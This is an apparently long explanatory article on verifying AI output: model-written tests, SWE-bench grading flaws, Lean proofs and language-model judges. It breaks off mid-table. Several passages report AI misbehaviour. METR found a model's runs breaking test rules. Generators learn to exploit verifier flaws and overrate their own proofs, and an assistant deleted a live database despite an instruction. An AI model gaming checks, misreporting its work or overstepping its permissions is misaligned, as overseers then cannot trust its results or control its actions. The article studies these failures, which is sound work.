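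Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose. The gap between them is more informative. Models that had seen the code often wrote tests that triggered the faulty behaviour but specified the wrong expected result. The gap didn't come from the number of tests or from line coverage, which exceeded 95% in most versions of the experiment. Asking the models to reason step by step or to review their own tests didn't close it.

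Faults in real software have the same effect. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 functions from open-source Java projects, working from either the faulty or the repaired version of each function. One faulty function compared two pieces of text and wrongly returned False when the program stored them in different ways. A model that saw this function wrote a test that required the wrong answer.

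When models worked from faulty code, 3.84% of their tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the repaired one, compared with 0.46% when they worked from repaired code. Faulty code also cut the share of tests that exposed the fault from 8.51% to 2.98%. The models that wrote the best tests from repaired code tended to be misled most by faulty code. The researchers suggest that a model that better understands what code does may be more likely to treat the code's behaviour as intended. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a reason to doubt that more capable models will solve this problem on their own.

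Changing the procedure helped more. Zhao and colleagues had each model write a description of what the function was meant to do, then write tests from the description without seeing the code. The average number of functions with at least one fault-finding test rose from 45 to 73. When the models saw the description and the code together, the average rose only to 52. A developer can separate the tests from the code in a similar way by asking for the tests first, or in a new conversation.

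A model can also write a test that is too loose to detect anything. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' attempts to make software faster, describes a test that required a function to handle 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The original, slow code took about 41 microseconds per call, so it passed too. Running a new test on the old code reveals this problem, because a useful test of a fix should fail before the fix and pass after it.

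### Tests that accept wrong answers

EvalPlus (2023) was an early attempt to measure how many wrong programs a standard set of tests accepts. According to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), it expanded older benchmarks of short Python problems to about 80 times as many tests and showed that the original tests were insufficient. Recent work has concentrated on SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, so they detect damage to existing features. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these problems that engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024.

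SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the developers changed for their own fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the projects' tests on passing patches from three coding tools, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write differential tests, meant to pass with the human fix and fail with the tool's patch, or the reverse. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix.

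Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. In one problem, a mathematics library in a certain mode rejected valid points with a message that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The tool's patch switched off the check in that mode, so the library would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates, and none of the benchmark's tests included such a point.

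Yu and colleagues searched harder for undetected errors. They used a language model to write tests for parts of the changed code that the existing tests never ran. They then had a model produce patches that were subtly wrong but still passed, and wrote further tests to reject them. Of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, the stronger tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. In one problem, the original tests used only passwords stored as text, so 25 patches passed even though they would have failed on a password stored as a number. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

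If all the rejections, old and new, were correct and the stronger tests missed nothing, the top agent got 189 of the 500 problems wrong, and the original tests accepted 83 of those patches. The original tests therefore missed 44% of the wrong patches, and 21% of the patches they accepted were wrong. These figures are uncertain because models helped decide which patches were wrong, and the stronger tests may reject some valid ones. *Probe to Generate* (2026), which tested ten agents with a different method, found smaller falls of 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The true number of wrong patches could be higher than either study found, since the new tests also have gaps.

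### Tests that reject right answers

The calculation also assumes, incorrectly, that the original tests rejected only wrong patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the problems.

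In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test file called a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a valid patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The developers of one project had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three even though the benchmark's description covered only one.

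The 59.4% comes from the problems on which o3 struggled, where broken tests are most likely. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated for flawed problems of all kinds.

Overly strict tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's later release notes, and the hidden tests required that parameter. A model that had never seen the real fix could have fixed the bug just as well and still failed the tests.

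OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

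Most of the flaws could make correct answers fail, but some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers chose overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks; the figure in the agent-assisted review was 4.1%. Models can also pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

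A benchmark's tests can accept some wrong answers, which raises the score, and reject some right ones, which lowers it, so an accurate average doesn't prove that the individual verdicts are sound. Adding tests catches more wrong answers but can also reject more right ones, especially if the new tests treat the human fix as the only right answer. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code. When a differential test finds a difference in behaviour, someone has to decide whether the original request allows it, and Wu and colleagues recommend recording unclear cases as uncertain. Reference answers can also be wrong, as some in a physics test set were.

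### Whether maintainers would merge passing code

A patch can pass good tests and still be unsuitable for a project. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project's main code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers were not told who had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted the AI results to allow for this strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

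Some of these patches were faulted only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the code or failed to fix the reported problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after comments. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results may not hold for current systems.

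The study also found that the share of patches maintainers would merge grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. This might mean that test scores overstate improvement, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release. The study is therefore stronger evidence that test scores are too high than that the gap is growing.

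METR found little sign of the opposite error. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI examined problems that a strong model repeatedly failed, while METR's small, non-random sample came from a pilot and a later check.

### Passing a test without doing the task

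Tests become less trustworthy when developers use them to train or select a system. In training, a shortcut that passes an imperfect test earns the same reward as a real solution. Programs that automatically repair code had a similar problem before language models existed. Wu and colleagues describe an analysis of two such programs in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

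Language models also sometimes pass a test without doing the task, and an evaluator's decision about how to score those runs can greatly change the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task difficulty by how long a human expert would take, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

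In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more runs that broke the test's rules than for any other public model in the same set-up. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours with those runs counted as failures, over 270 hours with them counted as successes, and 71 hours with them left out (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The lowest also depends on METR having found every such run, because any it missed still counted as a success.

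Wu and colleagues recommend that evaluators record which tests a system could see or run while it worked, and which they withheld until it finished. Passing the withheld tests is stronger evidence, because the system could not adjust its work to them. But these tests may still share the system's mistakes if the same model wrote them, and the system may pass them from memory if they come from a public project in its training data.

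## Machine-checked proofs

Unlike a test, a machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues describe such proofs as a way around the unreliability of language models in mathematics research. The model writes its proof in Lean, and the reader relies on Lean's check instead of on the model.

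### How Lean checks a proof

This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines, up to the `:=`, are the statement that if *a* and *b* are each twice some whole number, their sum is too. The last three lines are the proof. They name the two halves *m* and *n*, and give *m* + *n* as half of the sum. The word `omega` calls a program that does the remaining arithmetic.

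Lean expands these lines into a much longer proof in which every step follows by a fixed rule from a definition, an assumption or an earlier result. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, then checks this proof against the statement. If a model wrote *m* × *n* instead of *m* + *n*, the arithmetic would fail and Lean would reject the proof. A bug in `omega` couldn't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever `omega` produces.

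Once Lean's kernel accepts a proof, its author's reliability no longer matters. Suppose a model has only a 2% chance of writing a valid proof at each attempt, independently of the others. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 98%, and Lean will identify it. Shared errors can defeat a vote, but if fifty models make the same false step, Lean rejects all fifty proofs. A rejection shows only that one attempt failed, and the theorem may still be true.

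### What the user still has to trust

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Programmers keep the kernel small so that people can inspect it, and they have written separate checkers that can recheck the same proof. Separately written programs can share faults, as the missile-defence experiment showed, but a false proof would pass every checker only if they all shared the fault that let it through.

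Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's main mathematical library relies on three standard ones, but anyone can add another, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. Lean also accepts an unfinished proof, with a warning, if the author writes the placeholder `sorry` where a step is missing. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the "sorry" count was zero and took this to mean that every step was verified. A zero count doesn't guarantee that, because an added axiom can fill the same gap. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals both added axioms and uses of `sorry`.

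The statement is harder to check than the proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what the user intended. The definitions need checking too, since one line of Lean may depend on hundreds of them.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and a model writes one, along with a Lean proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returned an empty list would be useless, but the proof would still be valid because an empty list has no items out of order.

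Adding requirements rules out some wrong programs but can leave others. With the input [3, 1, 3], these outputs would all pass:

| Specification | Wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
| It is also as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It is also made up only of items from the input | [3, 3, 3] |
| It is in order and has the same distinct values as the input | [1, 3] |

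The missing requirement is that each item occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. For a program $f$, every list $L$ and every item $x$:

$$\text{count}(x, f(L)) = \text{count}(x, L)$$

Together with the requirement that the output be in order, this makes [1, 3, 3] the only possible output. The specification still doesn't limit how long the program can take. A program that tried arrangements until it found one in order would satisfy it, but could be extremely slow, since a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion arrangements.

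A developer can test a specification by planting errors, much as researchers test a reviewer. The developer writes some obviously wrong programs, such as one that always returns an empty list, and tries to prove that each satisfies the specification. If a proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. This test is especially useful when one model writes both the program and the specification, because the model may leave the same requirement out of both, as happens when models write tests for their own code.

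### Translating ordinary language into Lean

Ordinary mathematics also has to be translated into Lean, and small differences in meaning can change a theorem. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who translates a formula without noticing this may prove something different from what the textbook claims. A translation can also include assumptions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean will then accept a proof of the theorem even though nothing can satisfy its assumptions.

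Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof may differ from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The theorem was true, but the written proof was still wrong.

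Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to how people judge success. The model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, but no step compares the result with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model can only succeed by finding a different proof.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A famous open problem asks whether smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI published a written proof that they don't, along with a Lean version. In one step, the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs *m* + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it assumes more about the input. In another step, about pressure, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

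Neither mismatch shows that the main theorem is false, or even that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the pressure bound can't assume that Lean has checked it.

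The examples don't show how often translations go wrong. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can do in every case. Their result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a translator could correctly translate nearly all the papers people actually write.

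Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't establish that it matches the original, because somebody must then check the second translation too. Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help find mismatches, but they describe the necessary manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

Checking only the main statement is more manageable. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists then checked whether the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They said they were satisfied 15 days after the announcement, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. This was possible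 because Lean had checked the steps, so they only had to judge the statement and its definitions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 all had Lean proofs. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company wrote that its staff had helped to formalise them and took responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many of these had no Lean proof.

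Counts of the formalised results vary. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported at the time of release that 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, came with Lean code. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results were formalised. OpenAI had promised to add more formalisations, which may explain the difference, or the two counts may cover different things. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported a company representative's estimate that about 50% of the results were published without full verification.

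OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors, and one came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction used in two others, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting some of the claims. Fakti attributes the discovery to an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

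*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. Formalising all three would have stopped the error from spreading unnoticed. In Lean, a theorem that depends on an unproved result needs an axiom or a `sorry` in place of the missing proof, and either would show up in the theorem's list of axioms. The wrong sign could still have remained in the written manuscript if the model had corrected it only in the Lean version.

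Checking these results is especially important because OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and told it to present a full solution even if a problem was open. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,600 attempts produced wrong proofs and an informal review missed 1% of them. Then 36 wrong proofs would pass alongside at most 400 right ones, so at least 8% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Lean would reject those 36 if their statements were translated correctly. OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't replace these assumptions with real figures.

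Mathematicians have been cautious about the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have not been formalised. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been verified in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

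Reading the others may take a long time. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review for an earlier set of ten research problems. The quality of the writing makes this harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other work better than before. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. With a Lean proof, he would know whether the result was true, but he would still need a readable explanation to learn anything from it.

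An independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that AI companies supply formal proofs where possible. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group said its advice on the release was not an endorsement of the results.

### What a proof costs and where it can be used

Translating a finished proof into Lean can now be quick, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the Navier–Stokes solution took about 88 hours to find and 17 more to formalise and verify. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model finished another proof, about how waves concentrate, on 18 October 2026, and that the Lean version was ready the next day. These are OpenAI's own figures for prominent successes.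 They leave out proofs that the company tried and failed to formalise, as well as the human work of checking the statements, so they are a poor guide to how much time and work formalisation usually takes.

Proofs are suitable when correctness depends only on precise definitions, as it does for theorems and many algorithms. A company could prove that its refund software never pays out more than the purchase price, but not that a customer returned the goods, because a proof checker such as Lean has no access to the warehouse. The company could assume that the warehouse record is accurate, but someone would still have to check the record. Proof is even less useful for clinical notes or advice, since nobody can specify in advance everything that a good note or good advice must contain.

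A developer can sometimes prove something useful about the software around a model even when the model's own output can't be proved correct. An instruction didn't stop the Replit assistant from deleting a live database. If a developer proved that the permission system blocks every deletion command from the assistant, the proof would hold whatever the model wrote, as long as the specification covered every route to the database.

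## Language models as reviewers

A language model can review free-form work, such as a clinical note, that tests and proofs can't fully check. But the reviewer can be wrong for the same reasons as the model that produced the output.

### Four kinds of reviewer

Suppose tickets cost £12, children pay half, and a model has to work out the price for two adults and two children. It writes that (1) the adults pay £26, (2) the children pay £10 and (3) the total is £36. The total is right, but only because the mistakes in (1) and (2) cancel out. The adults should pay £24 and the children £12.

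A judge model is the quickest reviewer to set up, since it needs no special training. The developer gives a general-purpose model the problem, the solution and a rubric (a list of criteria), and asks for a verdict in a fixed format. The judge should accept the ticket solution if the rubric requires only the right total, but reject it if the rubric requires sound working. The developer can also show the judge two answers and ask which is better.

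A trained verifier learns from marked examples. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one in three steps:

1. They briefly trained a GPT-3 model to solve school mathematics problems.
2. The model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each solution by its final answer.
3. A second model learned from these marks to estimate the probability that a solution was correct.

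For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But solutions were marked only on their final answers, so the ticket solution would have counted as a good example. The verifier also gave some wrong solutions high scores. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400 and then fell, probably because larger sets contained more of these wrong solutions.

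Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a verifier to score each step instead. People labelled about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The verifier learned to estimate the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is right, and the score for a solution with $m$ steps is the product:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

If the verifier gives the three ticket steps probabilities of 5%, 10% and 95%, the solution's score is their product, about 0.5%. A sound three-step solution with 95% at every step scores 86%. Longer solutions score lower even when they are sound, so one with 20 steps at 95% each scores only 36%.

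Lightman and colleagues tested both kinds of trained verifier on 234 questions from recent exams, giving them 100 solutions to each question to choose from. The step verifier picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a final-answer verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, but training on step labels also worked better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

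Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and verifiers trained on those labels can do badly on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that these verifiers typically failed on harder mathematics and did worse than models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a generator trained to earn high scores from a step verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's flaws.

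A newer approach has the verifier write out its reasoning before it judges the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small verifier this way, using final outcomes rather than step labels. The verifier scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the wrong step in mathematical solutions. That was higher than the scores reported for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but lower than the score for o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. The GPT-5.4 version was labelled "Instruct" and may not have reasoned at length, so the comparison may understate what current models can do.

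A critic writes out its objections so that a person or another model can check them. For the ticket solution, a useful objection would quote step 1 and point out that 2 × 12 is 24. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic called CriticGPT, made by OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write the kind they ranked highly.

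When code contained errors that a language model had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. People had already found these errors, so the result doesn't show how well CriticGPT finds errors that people miss. CriticGPT also invented more bugs than human reviewers did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

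McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% got a similarly low rating. The difference doesn't measure how much the critic helped people find errors, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, and the critique may have swayed its readers.

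In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to check mathematical proofs against a rubric. The verifier lists the problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. During training, its reward was higher the closer its score was to a mathematician's. It could therefore receive a high reward for correctly giving a bad proof a low score, even if it had invented the problems it listed.

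The researchers closed the loophole with a second model that checked whether the verifier's objections were real and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the second model assigned those grades. Grading by human experts provides stronger evidence. For its hardest test, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem, reviewed each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians gave its proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. The system also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

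### When checking is easier than producing

A proof is correct only if every step is correct, so a reviewer can reject it by finding one wrong step. Cobbe and colleagues call verification a simpler task than generation, and they found that a verifier could help even when it was much smaller than the generator. They suspected that the small verifier relied on coarse cues instead of following the argument. Such cues work only when wrong solutions look different from right ones, which may be why reviewers struggle with the convincing errors of stronger generators.

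Finding a fault in a proof justifies rejecting it more strongly than finding none justifies accepting it. Repeated review, like repeated answers, helps only with random lapses. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 readings all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the proof misuses a theorem that the reviewer also misunderstands, all 64 readings may miss the error.

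Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when both require the same missing knowledge. Suppose a model gives the wrong birth year for a minor official. A reviewer without access to a source can catch the mistake only if it knows the right year, in which case it could have answered the question itself. Human reviewers have the same problem. McAleese and colleagues found that some contractors missed bugs because they didn't know the Python library involved, even though contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

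*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could correct its own answers. The model answered 100 factual questions without looking anything up and got 49 right. After reviewing its answers once it still had 49 right, and after a second review it had 43. When the researchers used the answer key to decide which answers the model should reconsider, the number rose to 59. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the model could sometimes produce a better answer but couldn't tell when it needed one. Giving the reviewer a document or a search tool changes the task, because the reviewer can then compare the claim with a record.

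### Models that review their own work

Huang and colleagues also tested self-review on reasoning problems. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer without outside feedback, and answered again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, because the review prompt often led it to switch to another plausible option.

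Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some used the answer key to stop the process once the model was right, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. The prompt's wording also mattered. Llama-2's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked for "serious problems", but only to 58.0% when it asked the model to verify its answer and explain.

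A short formula gives the change in accuracy. If $a$ is the original accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils, the change is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,f - a\,s$$

The more accurate a model is, the fewer right answers it can spoil when reviewing its own work before the review does more harm than good. A model that is right 60% of the time and fixes half of its errors becomes more accurate as long as it spoils fewer than 33% of its right answers. For a model that is right 95.5% of the time and also fixes half of its errors, the limit is 2.4%.

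Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a newer model trained to reason at length before it answers, introduced slightly more errors than it fixed when it revised its solutions to 1,319 school mathematics problems. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that it corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers but spoiled 31 of its 1,220 right ones. The test cut off the model's reasoning at a fixed length, and about half of the first attempts reached that limit, so the model might do better with a higher one.

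Reasoning models already check their work before they give a first answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found about 19 checks of single steps per solution, and about six checks of the whole solution after the model had found an answer. The early checks often corrected mistakes, and the corrected steps were more likely than the originals to lead to the right final answer. Previous studies had found that the late checks mostly restated the answer, whether or not it was right. A user who asks the model to look again is asking for another late check.

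*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often left an error in their own output uncorrected but corrected the same error when it came from a user. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026). *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" reduced the rate by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't do so unprompted.

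*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that they corrected their own false claims more often when researchers labelled the claims as coming from another source. A developer can get a similar effect by pasting the output into a new session for review, as *Cross-Context Review* recommends. The new session doesn't label the output as the model's own, but the reviewer is still the same model and has the same gaps in its knowledge.

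Agents that can run their own tests have more evidence about whether their work is correct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that completed tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents almost always checked their first complete solution, but they detected only 61% of the wrong ones. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time. When they reported no error, the solution was still wrong 48% of the time (the residual error rate).

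That rate is so high partly because the tasks were hard. Together, the averages imply that only about 30% of the first solutions were right. The agents also repaired only 49% of the errors they detected. Checking and revising still raised average accuracy by 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. An agent's own testing therefore helps improve its work, but is a weak reason to accept that work without another check.

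A separate checker doesn't guarantee that a model will correct its errors. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) used an outside checker to interrupt models while they were reasoning. Depending on the model, the checker flagged 22% to 72% of the answers that would have been wrong, and the models corrected 21% to 51% of those.

Training can make self-review more honest. Shao and colleagues noticed that their proof generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both the proof and its own assessment of the proof:

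$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

A worthless proof earns 0 if the generator rates it as perfect and 0.24 if the generator accurately describes its flaws. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. After this training, one model both wrote and reviewed the proofs for the competition results. However, the reward depended on the separate verifier, so errors that the verifier systematically missed would not have lowered it.

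### Biases in judge models

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces the study of judge biases to experiments in 2023, which found that judges often agreed with people but also favoured answers because of their position, their length or the model that wrote them. A judge with a position bias may, for example, tend to prefer the first answer it sees. Developers can detect this by swapping the order of the answers and asking again. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from the judges of 2026.

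Length bias has lasted longer. The same study found it in all five of the 2026 judges it tested. Longer answers are sometimes better, though, so a fair test has to separate padding from useful content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested these separately. All five of its judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off version of it in 88% to 100% of cases. When the extra length was only filler, some judges still tended to prefer the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers, so a developer can't correct for length in the same way for every judge.

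A judge's preference for its own outputs is harder to measure, because those outputs may deserve their high marks. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers seven languages, therefore compared each judge's preference for a related model with human verdicts and with the preferences of six control judges. Most judges favoured the related model more than either the humans or the control judges did. *Judging the Judges* found that the effect varied between models, so self-preference is common but not universal. Judges also favour unrelated models that make similar mistakes, so excluding the judge's own model family from a comparison doesn't fully remove the bias.

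A confident tone may also sway language models acting as judges, which would matter because models often state errors confidently. The closest measurements in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* are of emotional tone and appeals to authority, both of which still swayed the 2026 judges. Some changes of tone altered nearly every judge's verdict and others altered almost none, so a panel of judges would offer little protection against the changes that affect nearly all of them.

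### How well models find flawed reasoning in physics

Most of these studies used mathematics, code or general questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested model reviewers on difficult physics, using mistakes that current models had made naturally. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and numbered their steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step in the reasoning.

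Eight models then reviewed every solution without seeing the reference answer. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a reviewer flags and the share of sound ones it passes. The eight reviewers averaged 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Passing a solution with a false step counts as a miss, even if the final answer is right.

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
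|---|---|---|---|
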